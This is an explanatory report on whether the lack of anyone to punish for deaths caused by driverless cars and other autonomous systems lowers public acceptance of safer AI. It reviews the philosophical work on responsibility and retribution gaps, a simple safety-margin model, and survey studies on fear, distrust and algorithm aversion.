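# Public demand for punishment and the acceptance of safer AI

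## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems that act without moment-to-moment human control, especially driverless cars, sometimes injure or kill people. In many of these cases, no person did anything that deserves punishment. The systems may still cause fewer deaths than the people they replace. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about whether having no one who deserves punishment makes the public less willing to accept a safer system.

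In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year and driverless cars would kill 40. After some of the 100 deaths, police arrest a driver, a prosecutor brings charges and a court passes sentence. Nobody would stand trial for the 40 deaths, because the cars would have no drivers and no engineer would have intended the crashes or been reckless. An insurer would pay the families. Driverless cars would save 60 lives a year, yet a resident might feel that something is missing, and might even vote to keep the human drivers.

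The figures are invented, but a gap of that size is plausible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its own crash record with a benchmark for human drivers. Over about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58. There have been too few deaths to make the same comparison for fatal crashes. The Denver newspaper Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026 and reported no fault by the Waymo in any of them. In two, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Waymo's record therefore includes nothing yet like the 40 deaths in the example, but the legal oddity is already visible in minor offences. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes human drivers and driverless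 cars as existing in "two different legal realities", with police and state governments still working out how to punish a company whose car breaks the law.

### Blame, punishment, liability and compensation

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher uses the ordinary case of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, must pay the victim and goes to prison. These so often occur together that everyday speech calls them all "responsibility". A sufficiently autonomous machine separates them, because it can cause the injury without being the sort of thing that can be at fault.

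In a loose sense, a hurricane can be to blame for a wrecked harbour, or a cat for a broken vase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), philosophers nearly always set that sense aside and study blame as a response to a moral agent who has done something wrong. They disagree about whether this response is a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or a judgment joined to a desire or a change of attitude. The judgment is the useful part to isolate when studying public reactions, so this report uses "blame" to mean the judgment that someone is at fault for a harm. Blame in this sense need not include a wish to punish; a widow can hold a tired driver at fault for her husband's death without wanting him punished.

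Researchers have not always separated blame from the response people think is deserved. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point out that an experiment by Waytz and colleagues on autonomous vehicle crashes included the deserved response in its measure of blame: punishing the engineer, punishing the company financially, or destroying the car. We can't tell from a high score on such a measure whether people wanted anyone to suffer.

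The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines punishment as an intentionally burdensome and condemnatory imposition on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, by someone who claims the authority to impose it. Taxes are not punishment under this definition because their purpose is not to burden people. A parking ticket is a mere penalty, since it may deter without expressing society's condemnation. A regulator's fine on a car company could well be a mere penalty too, in which case people who want condemnation may not count it as punishment. Condemnation also connects punishment to blame. The connections that Brink and Nelkin (2024) list include the ideas that punishment expresses blame and that it is justified only when its target is an apt target of blame.

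Liability is a legal duty to pay for or answer for a harm, and it can exist without fault. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, calls it almost undeniable that English private law can make people who are not morally culpable compensate others. Compensation is the payment, which victims usually get through a civil case. The victim decides whether to bring that case, and it stays between the victim and the defendant, whereas in a criminal case the whole political community calls the defendant to answer. All 40 families in the city could therefore be fully compensated without anyone being publicly condemned. Danaher thinks compensation is fairly easy to fix through strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of fault), rules that make one party answer for another, or a social insurance fund. Unpaid victims are a real worry about AI, but that worry is separate from the public demand for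 punishment.

### Retribution and the other reasons to punish

Retribution is punishment given because a wrongdoer deserves it, whatever good or harm follows. People also punish to deter, which means discouraging the offender and others from similar acts, and to incapacitate, which means making the offender unable to reoffend. They also punish to condemn, which means putting on public record that the act was wrong. Condemnation does not strictly require suffering, since a conviction without a sentence would already condemn the act.

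When a machine causes a death, it matters a good deal why the public wants punishment. A software update or a recall can stop every car in a fleet from repeating a fatal error, which no prison sentence can do for human drivers, and heavy damages can deter a manufacturer. If the public wants punishment for the sake of prevention, the city can therefore provide that prevention without a trial. It cannot provide retribution this way, because retribution requires somebody who deserves to suffer. Condemnation requires at least somebody who did wrong.

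*Retributive Justice* (2014), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents a thought experiment meant to isolate the retributive motive. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to commit any violent crime and has enough money not to need other crimes. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choosing, on condition that he regularly visits an island prison and poses for video in prison clothes. The public would see the footage and believe he was suffering. Prison isn't needed to incapacitate him, the footage would deter others, and nobody would ever discover the deception. Many people still feel that the sentence would be unjust. Their remaining objection is that he does not get what he deserves, although some of their discomfort may be about the lie.

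Retributivism as a theory also forbids punishing anyone who does not deserve it. A strict retributivist can therefore see nothing wrong with the lack of punishment for the 40 deaths, because no guilty person has escaped it. The public may want punishment even when nobody deserves it, and three terms help describe what can go wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm from an autonomous system for which no one can fairly bear responsibility. A retribution gap, Danaher's term, is the mismatch between people's wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. A satisfaction gap, a term used by Ungless and colleagues, is the shortfall between what victims and the public expect of punishment for AI harm and what the law delivers. The last two gaps can occur separately. If a court jailed a blameless engineer and this satisfied the public, the satisfaction gap would close even though nobody deserved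 the punishment. If an executive knowingly released a deadly car and received only a small fine, the public would be dissatisfied even though someone did deserve punishment.

A guilty punishable party would close both gaps. A punishable party is a person or organisation that the law can punish for the harm and that the public regards as a fitting target. A car that people would like to see crushed does not qualify if no court can convict it, and neither does a company that a court can fine if the public thinks it is the wrong target.

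### Five claims in a chain

The thesis that a missing culprit holds back safer AI is really five claims, each resting on the one before:

1. People want punishment for its own sake, and not only for the safety it brings.
2. The machine is no fitting target for it.
3. No person or firm takes the machine's place.
4. The unmet wish makes people less willing to accept the machine.
5. Lower acceptance delays safer AI.

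Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all of them are true is about one in three.

The argument fails at its first step if people punish mainly to be safe, because a safer car already gives them most of what they want. It also fails if punishing the machine satisfies them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) flatly denies that giving a machine a negative score, changing its value system, restricting it or disconnecting it has the same effect as punishing a human being. That claim concerns the effect on the machine, but Ungless and colleagues argue that the public's desire to punish an AI system depends on how people perceive it, so people may want to punish one that is neither culpable nor able to experience punishment.

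A firm or a manager might be punished in place of the AI. The law already tends towards this, and *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* places moral and legal responsibility on the people and organisations that build and run these systems. It is less clear whether punishing a substitute would satisfy anyone. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mulligan for the idea that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from a source other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

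An unmet wish for punishment does not necessarily lower acceptance of safer AI. A person can be furious with a car company and still get into the car, just as people keep flying with airlines they have complained about. Danaher argues that the gap exists, and the consequences he draws from it are scapegoating, distrust of the law and an opening for critics of retribution. He does not predict that people will turn down safer machines.

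Lower acceptance delays safer AI only if customers stay away or if voters or a regulator act on it. In November 2026, California took Waymo's cars off its freeways after what the company called encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The state's stated reason was danger on the road. The order is therefore evidence that an authority can halt a driverless service quickly, but not that it would do so because no one could be blamed.

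### How much safer would AI have to be?

The required safety margin is how much less harm than humans an AI system must cause before a person accepts it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths needs no margin, since 99 deaths are better than 100. Someone who also minds when deaths go unpunished does need one, and a small model with invented numbers illustrates how large it might be. The model provides no evidence about real people.

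The idea that people might count some deaths more heavily than others has a precedent in safety policy. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two surveys, one face to face and one online, in which respondents put a premium on preventing deaths from a failure of the rail system over deaths from an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. The Health and Safety Executive's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes work that the British safety regulator had already commissioned on public attitudes to blame for a death. Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* argues that current forms of quantified risk assessment are inadequate. None of this work measures the weight people give to a missing punishment, and Covey and colleagues varied the victim's responsibility instead. But it does make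 it reasonable to assume that people weight deaths unequally.

Let each death count 1, and let each death that goes unpunished count r more. With r = 1, an unpunished death weighs twice as much as a punished one. Human drivers kill H people a year, and courts punish someone for a share p of those deaths, so a share 1 − p goes unpunished. The total weight of human driving is

H × (1 + r(1 − p)).

AI kills A people a year, and nobody faces punishment for any of them. The total weight of AI driving is

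A × (1 + r).

The person accepts AI when its total is no larger than the human total, that is, when

A/H ≤ (1 + r(1 − p)) / (1 + r).

The safety margin is 1 − A/H, the proportion by which AI cuts deaths. It must therefore be at least

1 − (1 + r(1 − p)) / (1 + r) = p × r/(1 + r).

When r = 1, AI has to be 10% safer if courts punish someone for a fifth of human-caused deaths (p = 0.2), and 25% safer if they punish someone for half (p = 0.5).

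The fraction r/(1 + r) is always below 1, so the margin can never exceed p, however strong the wish to punish. A person with an enormous r judges the choice almost entirely by unpunished deaths. With p = 0.5, human drivers in the city leave 50 deaths a year unpunished and driverless cars leave 40, so even this person chooses the driverless cars. To reject them on these grounds, a resident would have to think that courts punish someone for more than 60% of the deaths human drivers cause, and would also need a large r. At p = 0.7, for example, r has to be above 6. How often drivers who kill are punished therefore matters at least as much as how badly people want them punished.

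Now suppose that courts punish someone for a share q of AI-caused deaths. The weight of AI driving falls to A × (1 + r(1 − q)), and the same steps give a required margin of

1 − (1 + r(1 − p)) / (1 + r(1 − q)).

| p (human-caused deaths punished) | q (AI-caused deaths punished) | r | Required safety margin | Most AI deaths accepted per 100 human-caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 90 |
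| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 45% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | about 14% | about 86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 100 |

The law could remove the extra margin by finding a culprit for AI-caused deaths as often as it does for deaths caused by human drivers, even if that is not every time. However, punishing a scapegoat counts the same in this calculation as punishing a guilty executive, so a legal system could eliminate the margin unfairly.

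The model omits much else. It describes one person, whereas a city has many, with different values of r and unequal influence on policy. It treats a suspended licence and ten years in prison as the same punishment. It omits every other reason for wanting AI to be much safer than humans, such as fear or distrust of the company. It also uses the true value of p, although people can act only on what they believe p to be. At r = 1, a resident who believes that courts punish someone for 90% of the deaths human drivers cause, when the real figure is 20%, will demand a margin of 45% instead of 10%.

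The most doubtful assumption is that an AI-caused death without a culprit feels like an unpunished death. It might feel more like a death by lightning, where there was never anyone to punish, and so count as only 1. If each of the 100 human-caused deaths resulted from someone's wrongdoing and half the wrongdoers went unpunished, the human total at r = 1 would be 150. The same resident, with the same wish to see the guilty punished, would then prefer driverless cars even if they killed 149 people.

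## The view that people need someone to punish

People don't resent lightning, but they may feel differently when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. A company designed the car, someone sent it onto the road, and the car seemed to choose the fatal turn. People who see that much agency behind a death may well look for a culprit. Since 2004, several philosophers and lawyers have argued that people will often fail to find one, and that this failure matters in itself.

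### Machines that nobody fully controls

The argument began with Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from its manual what the machine will do, and so takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

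This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robotic pet dog that tries out different gaits and finds that galloping saves its battery. It gallops through the apartment, collides with a small child and injures him. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error no longer proves that somebody built the machine badly. Blaming the manufacturer is then unfair under the same principle that used to justify it.

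But Matthias did not expect people to reject such machines. He called giving them up "not a realistic option", since most citizens want the medical diagnosis and traffic control that simpler programs can't provide. He also gave the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Society blames nobody and shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance for other blameless accidents. Although losing a vehicle is nothing like losing a child, the example shows that a responsibility gap need not produce a demand for punishment.

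In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used the gap to argue against deployment. He imagines an autonomous military aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft makes the decision.

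The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict what it will do, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because officers who fire artillery accept the risk that shells will land off target. But this weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer would be answering for decisions outside his or her control.

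The only remaining candidate for punishment is the aircraft itself. Sparrow does not think destroying it would be punishment, even if it might appear to satisfy "our psychological need for revenge". To be punished, the machine would have to be able to suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a soldier's place. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain more like child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape a commander's full control but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

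Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies "like vermin" and denies grieving relatives the explanation they are entitled to. He accepts that war will produce occasional accidents for which nobody can fairly answer, but concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons that typically leave nobody to answer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must answer for every action in a war, but think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept the responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility.

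Much of this may not apply to driverless cars. Sparrow's argument is about what armies owe their enemies and includes no prediction about public opinion, although Kneer and Christen later tested how members of the public judge his case. His aircraft also kills on purpose, whereas a car that misjudges a junction is more like the stray artillery shell. If applied to roads, his condition could rule out the hypothetical city's driverless cars even though they kill far fewer people than human drivers do. But Sparrow applies it only to war, and few people would want to extend it that far.

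### Danaher's argument, premise by premise

Danaher moved the question from the battlefield to everyday life, and from what we owe the dead to what people want. He does not object to autonomous robots. His argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to attach retributive blame to that agent or to someone responsible for it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of these outcomes.
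3. People will therefore look to attach retributive blame to robots, or to the people behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor their makers will be appropriate subjects of that blame.
5. If people look for an appropriate subject and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

"Retributive blame" here means blame that makes someone deserve punishment. Danaher argues that it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so an engineer's ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

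Danaher supports the first premise with three kinds of evidence. Humans readily see agency in things that move by themselves. All human societies punish, and in experiments people will punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. He also argues, relying mainly on experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, that people punish according to what the offender deserves. All of this may be true without establishing the premise, because people who want to punish a known wrongdoer may not search for one whenever an agent causes harm. A car that brakes too late has not obviously broken a norm. The tendency to see agency everywhere is supposed to fill this gap in the argument, but someone can see a dog as an agent without thinking it deserves punishment.

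The second premise is much safer to assume, and it holds even if robots reduce total harm. In the hypothetical city, deaths caused by machines rise from 0 to 40 even as total deaths fall.

The fourth premise has two halves. Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that culpability requires. He also points to our unsatisfying experience with companies, another kind of non-human agent. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people called for individual bankers to suffer, and fines on the banks did not satisfy them. A fine on a car manufacturer might not satisfy people either. But in 2008 much of the public believed that particular bankers were guilty. The same people might accept a corporate fine if they thought no individual had done wrong.

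The makers neither intend nor recklessly risk behaviour that a machine develops on its own and that they could not have expected. Any remaining fault is slight and shared by a large team. Danaher rejects the view that building any highly autonomous machine is reckless, which would make the makers guilty every time. One reason is that we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. But he does not claim that makers are never to blame. A company that hid a known defect would be an appropriate target for punishment, so the size of the gap depends on how often deaths come from faults of that sort.

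Danaher considers two ways of closing the gap. The first is to let people blame the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher replies that cars and drones do not look human enough to attract much blame. He also worries that manufacturers might design machines to attract it, and so escape blame they deserved. The second is to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A rule that strict would punish managers who did not deserve it, and could slow or block the development of safer cars.

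Danaher expects the gap to affect even people who don't share the wish to punish. The most direct risk is scapegoating, since angry people may settle for punishing an engineer or manager who doesn't deserve it. He also sees a threat to the rule of law. Here he draws on the legal scholar Paul Robinson and his co-authors, who argue that people share fairly fixed intuitions about who deserves what. If courts repeatedly find nobody to punish when the public feels that someone should suffer, people may lose trust in the law, and some may turn to vigilantism. Robinson's critics reply that intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change. If they are right, the gap may shrink as people get used to machines, which is why Danaher thinks the gap gives opponents of retribution an opportunity.

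### Why another target may not satisfy victims

Danaher suspects that people who punish a maker will remain unsatisfied. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, explains why that might happen. She asks the reader to imagine being hit by a car in a society where a charity immediately pays injured pedestrians as much as any court would award. The driver walks away and may never think of the victim again. Mulligan expects the reader to feel a "nagging frustration" despite the money.

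She traces this frustration to the victim's desire for revenge, which, unlike retribution, is personal. In her account, revenge aims at satisfaction, in which the victim recovers the standing and power lost through the injury. Making the offender suffer is only one way to achieve this. An apology can help, and so can a court's public judgment, as when the singer Taylor Swift won a symbolic one dollar from a DJ in a groping case. Some of what looks like a need for punishment may therefore be a need for acknowledgement, which an authority could partly meet by declaring publicly that the victim should not have been hurt.

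Mulligan's best-known claim is that "human victims cannot necessarily choose to derive satisfaction from arbitrarily different sources". Suppose a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers cannot explain why. She argues that the most reasonable conclusion is that the robot itself caused the damage. The law can make the manufacturer pay, but a victim who sees the robot as the cause will stay angry at the robot.

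The word "necessarily" leaves room for victims who do accept a substitute, and Mulligan offers no experiment to show how common they are. Her examples of anger at machines include a man who shot down a drone over his house and characters in the film *Office Space* who destroy a printer with a baseball bat. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence on the apparent cause. Some participants read scenarios that included the AI's developer, and others read versions without one. Where the AI had low or medium agency, adding the developer did not significantly change the difference between the blame people gave the AI and the blame they gave the human, so it did not draw blame away from the AI in particular. That fits Mulligan's claim, but the study measured blame and causation, and someone who blames a machine may still be content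 to see a company pay.

Mulligan's argument also fits driverless cars less well than it fits her gardener. She expects people to be angry with the manufacturer when a part fails, and to suspect the developer or manufacturer when many similar devices make the same error, even if nobody can explain it. Cars that share software are likely to share errors, so on her account repeated crashes of the same kind would make people angry with the company, which a court can punish.

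She also disagrees with Danaher about robots, because she thinks taking revenge on one could satisfy its victim. She is one of several writers who propose legal ways to punish robots. If she is right, the law could give victims what they want without finding a guilty human.

Ungless and colleagues treat this disagreement as a research question. They fear a satisfaction gap whether the law punishes a human in the AI's place or punishes the AI in a way that people do not recognise as punishment, such as deleting it. They borrow a standard set of conditions for deserved punishment, including acting wrongly, freely and culpably, and suggest that an AI can appear to meet them. Earlier experiments by Lima and colleagues show why this is hard to settle by argument. Participants said they wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that doing so would achieve retribution or deterrence. Ungless and colleagues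 therefore call for direct studies of what would satisfy people. They warn that bad feelings can outlast the harmful technology and that a legal system that ignores public beliefs may lose legitimacy.

### From an unmet wish to a rejected machine

If these arguments are right, we should expect frustrated victims, scapegoats and distrust of the courts. But the wish to punish can keep a safer machine off the road only if it influences somebody's decision, and the papers mostly leave open how it would. It could plausibly do so in four ways.

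People might foresee the gap and oppose driverless cars because of it. Someone who has never heard of a fatal driverless crash could imagine one and realise that nobody would face trial. Mulligan's story about the charity suggests that people can feel this kind of frustration in advance when a writer describes the situation to them. It is much less clear that they do so unprompted, since someone thinking about driverless cars may worry about the brakes long before wondering whether anyone would be tried for a death. Researchers could describe two equally safe cars to different groups and vary only whether a court could punish someone for a death. If both groups accepted the cars equally, that would count heavily against the idea that people oppose the cars because they foresee the gap. If people accepted the car more readily when someone could be punished, that would show that they care about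 punishment once someone mentions it, but not that they think of it themselves.

People who want someone to punish might also refuse to use the system. This seems unlikely to matter much for cars, because passengers choose mainly on price, convenience and personal safety. Pedestrians and other drivers may care more about having someone to punish, but they don't decide whether the passenger takes the ride. Patients, by contrast, are the potential victims and can often refuse. But Matthias's medical example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so a patient who refused it might get no diagnosis. A fall in passenger numbers after a fatal crash would not show that people wanted someone to punish, because fear would have the same effect. The view would gain support if passengers returned once prosecutors charged someone, and lose support if they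 returned only after engineers fixed the fault.

People who cannot refuse an AI system can still oppose it through politics. They do not need to foresee the harm, since one death can start a campaign. Ungless and colleagues note that AI harms may create demand for tighter regulation, but they set that demand aside to focus on punishing the AI. Campaigners against autonomous weapons already use the lack of anyone to blame as an argument. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* quotes the Stop Killer Robots campaign as warning that an "accountability gap would make it difficult to ensure justice, especially for victims." This shows that organised campaigners find the argument useful against machines designed to kill, but not that voters would apply it to safer cars.

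The public reaction to a crash in London could easily be misread as a demand for someone to punish. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car turning across the Old Kent Road collided with a motorbike. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*, describes how many people who saw a photograph on the social network Bluesky took it as proof that such cars were dangerous and should not be allowed on British streets. Calls for a ban came quickly, but the complaint he reports was about danger, and people who reply to a post are not a representative sample of the public. A better test would compare demands for a ban after similar crashes in which prosecutors did and did not charge someone. If the demands were equally strong in both cases, the lack of a culprit would not be driving them. Officials might also resist such demands, and critics who would discount the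 wish to punish think they should.

The remaining route is through juries. In a civil case, an American jury may be able to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. Angry jurors could raise the cost of driverless cars until companies increased their prices or left the market, but the awards would have to be large. Suppose the hypothetical city's driverless cars travel 8 billion miles a year and kill 40 people. Awards of $5 million per death would total $200 million, or 2.5 cents a mile. Awards of $50 million per death would come to 25 cents a mile, which passengers would probably notice.

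The argument that juries could delay safer AI is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody is punished in the machine's place. Jurors who punish a company have found a target, and if the award satisfies them, the delay to safer cars comes from punishment rather than from a lack of it. Jurors might instead put the fault on the machine. Where a court divides damages by share of fault, the victim may never collect the share assigned to a machine with no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses mock jurors to study how people reassign fault from generative AI systems. If jurors generally moved fault away from companies, or gave smaller awards when no human was to blame, juries would be unlikely to delay safer AI.

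If the people who most wanted punishment after a machine killed someone accepted the machine as readily as everyone else, that would count against all four routes, because it would suggest that the wish to punish has little influence on acceptance. If they accepted it less readily, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who already dislikes AI may both want it punished and want it gone.

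## The view that resistance has other causes

People can refuse a ride in a driverless car without thinking about who would stand trial after a crash. They may be afraid of the car, think they drive better than it does, or distrust the company that runs it. If reasons like these explain most of the resistance, giving the public someone to punish would do little to speed the adoption of safer AI.

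Woods (2022) argues that people "routinely prefer worse-performing humans over better-performing robots" on roads and in courts, the military and hospitals. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a human. The term doesn't explain the reluctance, so a wish for someone to punish could be part of the cause. Researchers have tested more specific explanations in studies of driverless cars.

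### How safe a car people say they would ride in

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 American participants. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They took the safety levels they used from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. RAND estimated that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

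The first study used answers from 1,745 people in a nationally representative sample. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and half imagined that the companies had calculated how safe each of their human drivers was. Everyone then used a slider from 0 to 100 to set the minimum percentage by which the car or driver had to be safer than the average human driver before they would accept a ride. At 10% the car would avoid a tenth of the accidents that average drivers have, and at 100% all of them. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer.

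On another slider, respondents estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Most people can be safer than average, because a few terrible drivers can cause a large share of accidents, but hardly by that much.

The human-driver group lets the researchers separate overrated skill from algorithm aversion. Someone who turns down the car only because they think they drive better should also turn down an equally safe Uber driver. Any extra reluctance about the car is algorithm aversion. Shariff and colleagues found signs of both. Among people asked about the car, those who rated their own driving above the 90% level had about 77% lower odds of accepting a car at that level. Respondents also accepted human drivers more readily than cars at the 75% and 90% levels, with no reliable difference at 10% or 50%.

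In this comparison, people also demanded a great deal of Uber drivers, even though a court can try a driver who kills a passenger. The lack of anyone to punish can therefore explain only the additional demand they made of the car.

The second study, with 896 people, replaced the percentage of accidents avoided with a ranking. Respondents said what share of American drivers the car or driver would have to beat, and where they ranked themselves. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People again demanded more of the car, but the difference depended on how they rated their own driving. Among those who did not place themselves above the 90th percentile, the odds of accepting a driver at that level were about five and a half times the odds of accepting an equally safe car. Those who did were reluctant to accept either, and the ratio was only about 1.4.

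In the third study, the researchers tried to correct this overconfidence by telling about half of the 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves, using physical attractiveness, teaching ability and driving as examples. The lesson lowered participants' average ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. Participants who received it also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Across the whole study, participants wanted self-driving cars to be at about the 79th percentile and human drivers at about the 68th.

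That result weakens the popular explanation that people reject driverless cars because they overrate their own driving. If overrating were the main cause, correcting it should have made the car more acceptable. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, still blames it for slowing adoption. The link between self-ratings and safety demands in the earlier studies may partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers on sliders. But a single short lesson may have been too weak to change how people view machines.

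Something else must explain the 11-point difference between the car and the human driver, and one possible explanation is the lack of a culprit. Shariff and colleagues did not ask whether participants would want anyone punished, so their studies can neither confirm nor rule this out. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, write that Shariff and colleagues' paper attributes the high demands partly to greater moral outrage at harm by machines, but none of the three studies measured outrage.

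The high percentages may also partly reflect how people used the slider. The researchers suspect that many people in the first study treated it as a ranking, but a car that is safer than 90% of drivers need not have 90% fewer accidents. People who would never ride in a driverless car could only answer 100, so some of the highest answers may have been refusals.

### The risk people tolerate on the roads

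Asking people what risk they would accept from traffic in general comes closer to what a voter has to decide. Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Liu, Wang and Vincent added 549 people in South Korea and analysed the two countries together in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated a series of risks, such as one person in 10,000 dying in a crash each year. They could answer that they would never accept the risk, found it hard to accept, found it easy to accept or fully accepted it. The researchers plotted the share who chose one of the last two answers against the frequency of the risk, and fitted a curve for each kind of car. The curves show how rare deaths had to be for half of people, for example, to accept the risk. Dividing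 that frequency for human-driven cars by the frequency for self-driving cars shows how many times safer self-driving cars had to be for as many people to accept them.

For deaths, the average ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, equivalent to required safety margins of about 82% and 79%.

The results for minor crashes are harder to explain by a wish to punish. For crashes that only damaged property, people in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be 3.5 times as safe, which means about 71% less risk. Hardly anyone expects a driver to go to prison for a dented bumper, so people lose little chance to punish when a machine causes the dent. Most of the extra safety they want for fatal crashes therefore probably has some other cause. A wish to punish may partly explain why the ratios were higher for deaths, but the ratios did not rise consistently with severity. For injuries, the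 ratio was 4.0 in South Korea but only 2.4 in China.

People may also tolerate far more risk than they say they will. Half of the South Korean participants said they would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate on the roads they already used was 8.5, so a regulator who took their answers literally would have to ban human drivers as well.

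Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the difference. They asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi, either human-driven or self-driving, that was as safe as an average human driver. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride was 6.1 for the human-driven taxi and 4.6 for the self-driving one. Students felt much more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi and trusted its driving less. Once the researchers controlled for fear and trust, the type of taxi no longer had a significant effect on willingness to ride. Fear accounted for roughly three times as much of the difference as trust did.

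A wish to punish therefore explains little of the reluctance, unless it works by making people more afraid or less trusting. The trust question covered only driving performance, so it did not indirectly measure whether students expected someone to be held responsible for a crash. But the researchers measured all these attitudes at the same time, and a student who disliked the idea of a self-driving taxi might have reported both fear and reluctance for that reason. Greater safety made the taxi acceptable without providing anyone to blame for a crash. When another group of 120 South Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, they were about as willing to ride in it as the earlier students were to ride with a human driver, though they still found it more frightening.

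### Betrayal, control and distrust

People can react in a distinct way when a safety product causes the harm it is supposed to prevent. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff offered people two cars with different airbags. With one airbag, a person in a serious accident had a 2% risk of dying. With the other, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag would deploy with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

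In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second. One of those 101 would be killed by the airbag. Shariff and colleagues report that people in this research preferred the less effective product if it let them avoid even a slight chance of betrayal. Taken literally, choosing the first airbag means counting one death by airbag as worse than 100 ordinary deaths. Few people would defend that trade-off if they saw it written out, so those who choose the first airbag are probably reacting to the idea of a lethal airbag rather than weighing the numbers.

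*Safety First?*, by Koehler and Gershoff, supports this reading. In five studies, more people chose the safer option when something dampened their emotional response, such as positive imagery, a picture of the risks or having to choose for somebody else. None of these changes gave people anyone to punish. But their earlier paper, *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), argued that avoiding a product that might betray you may not be a mistake.

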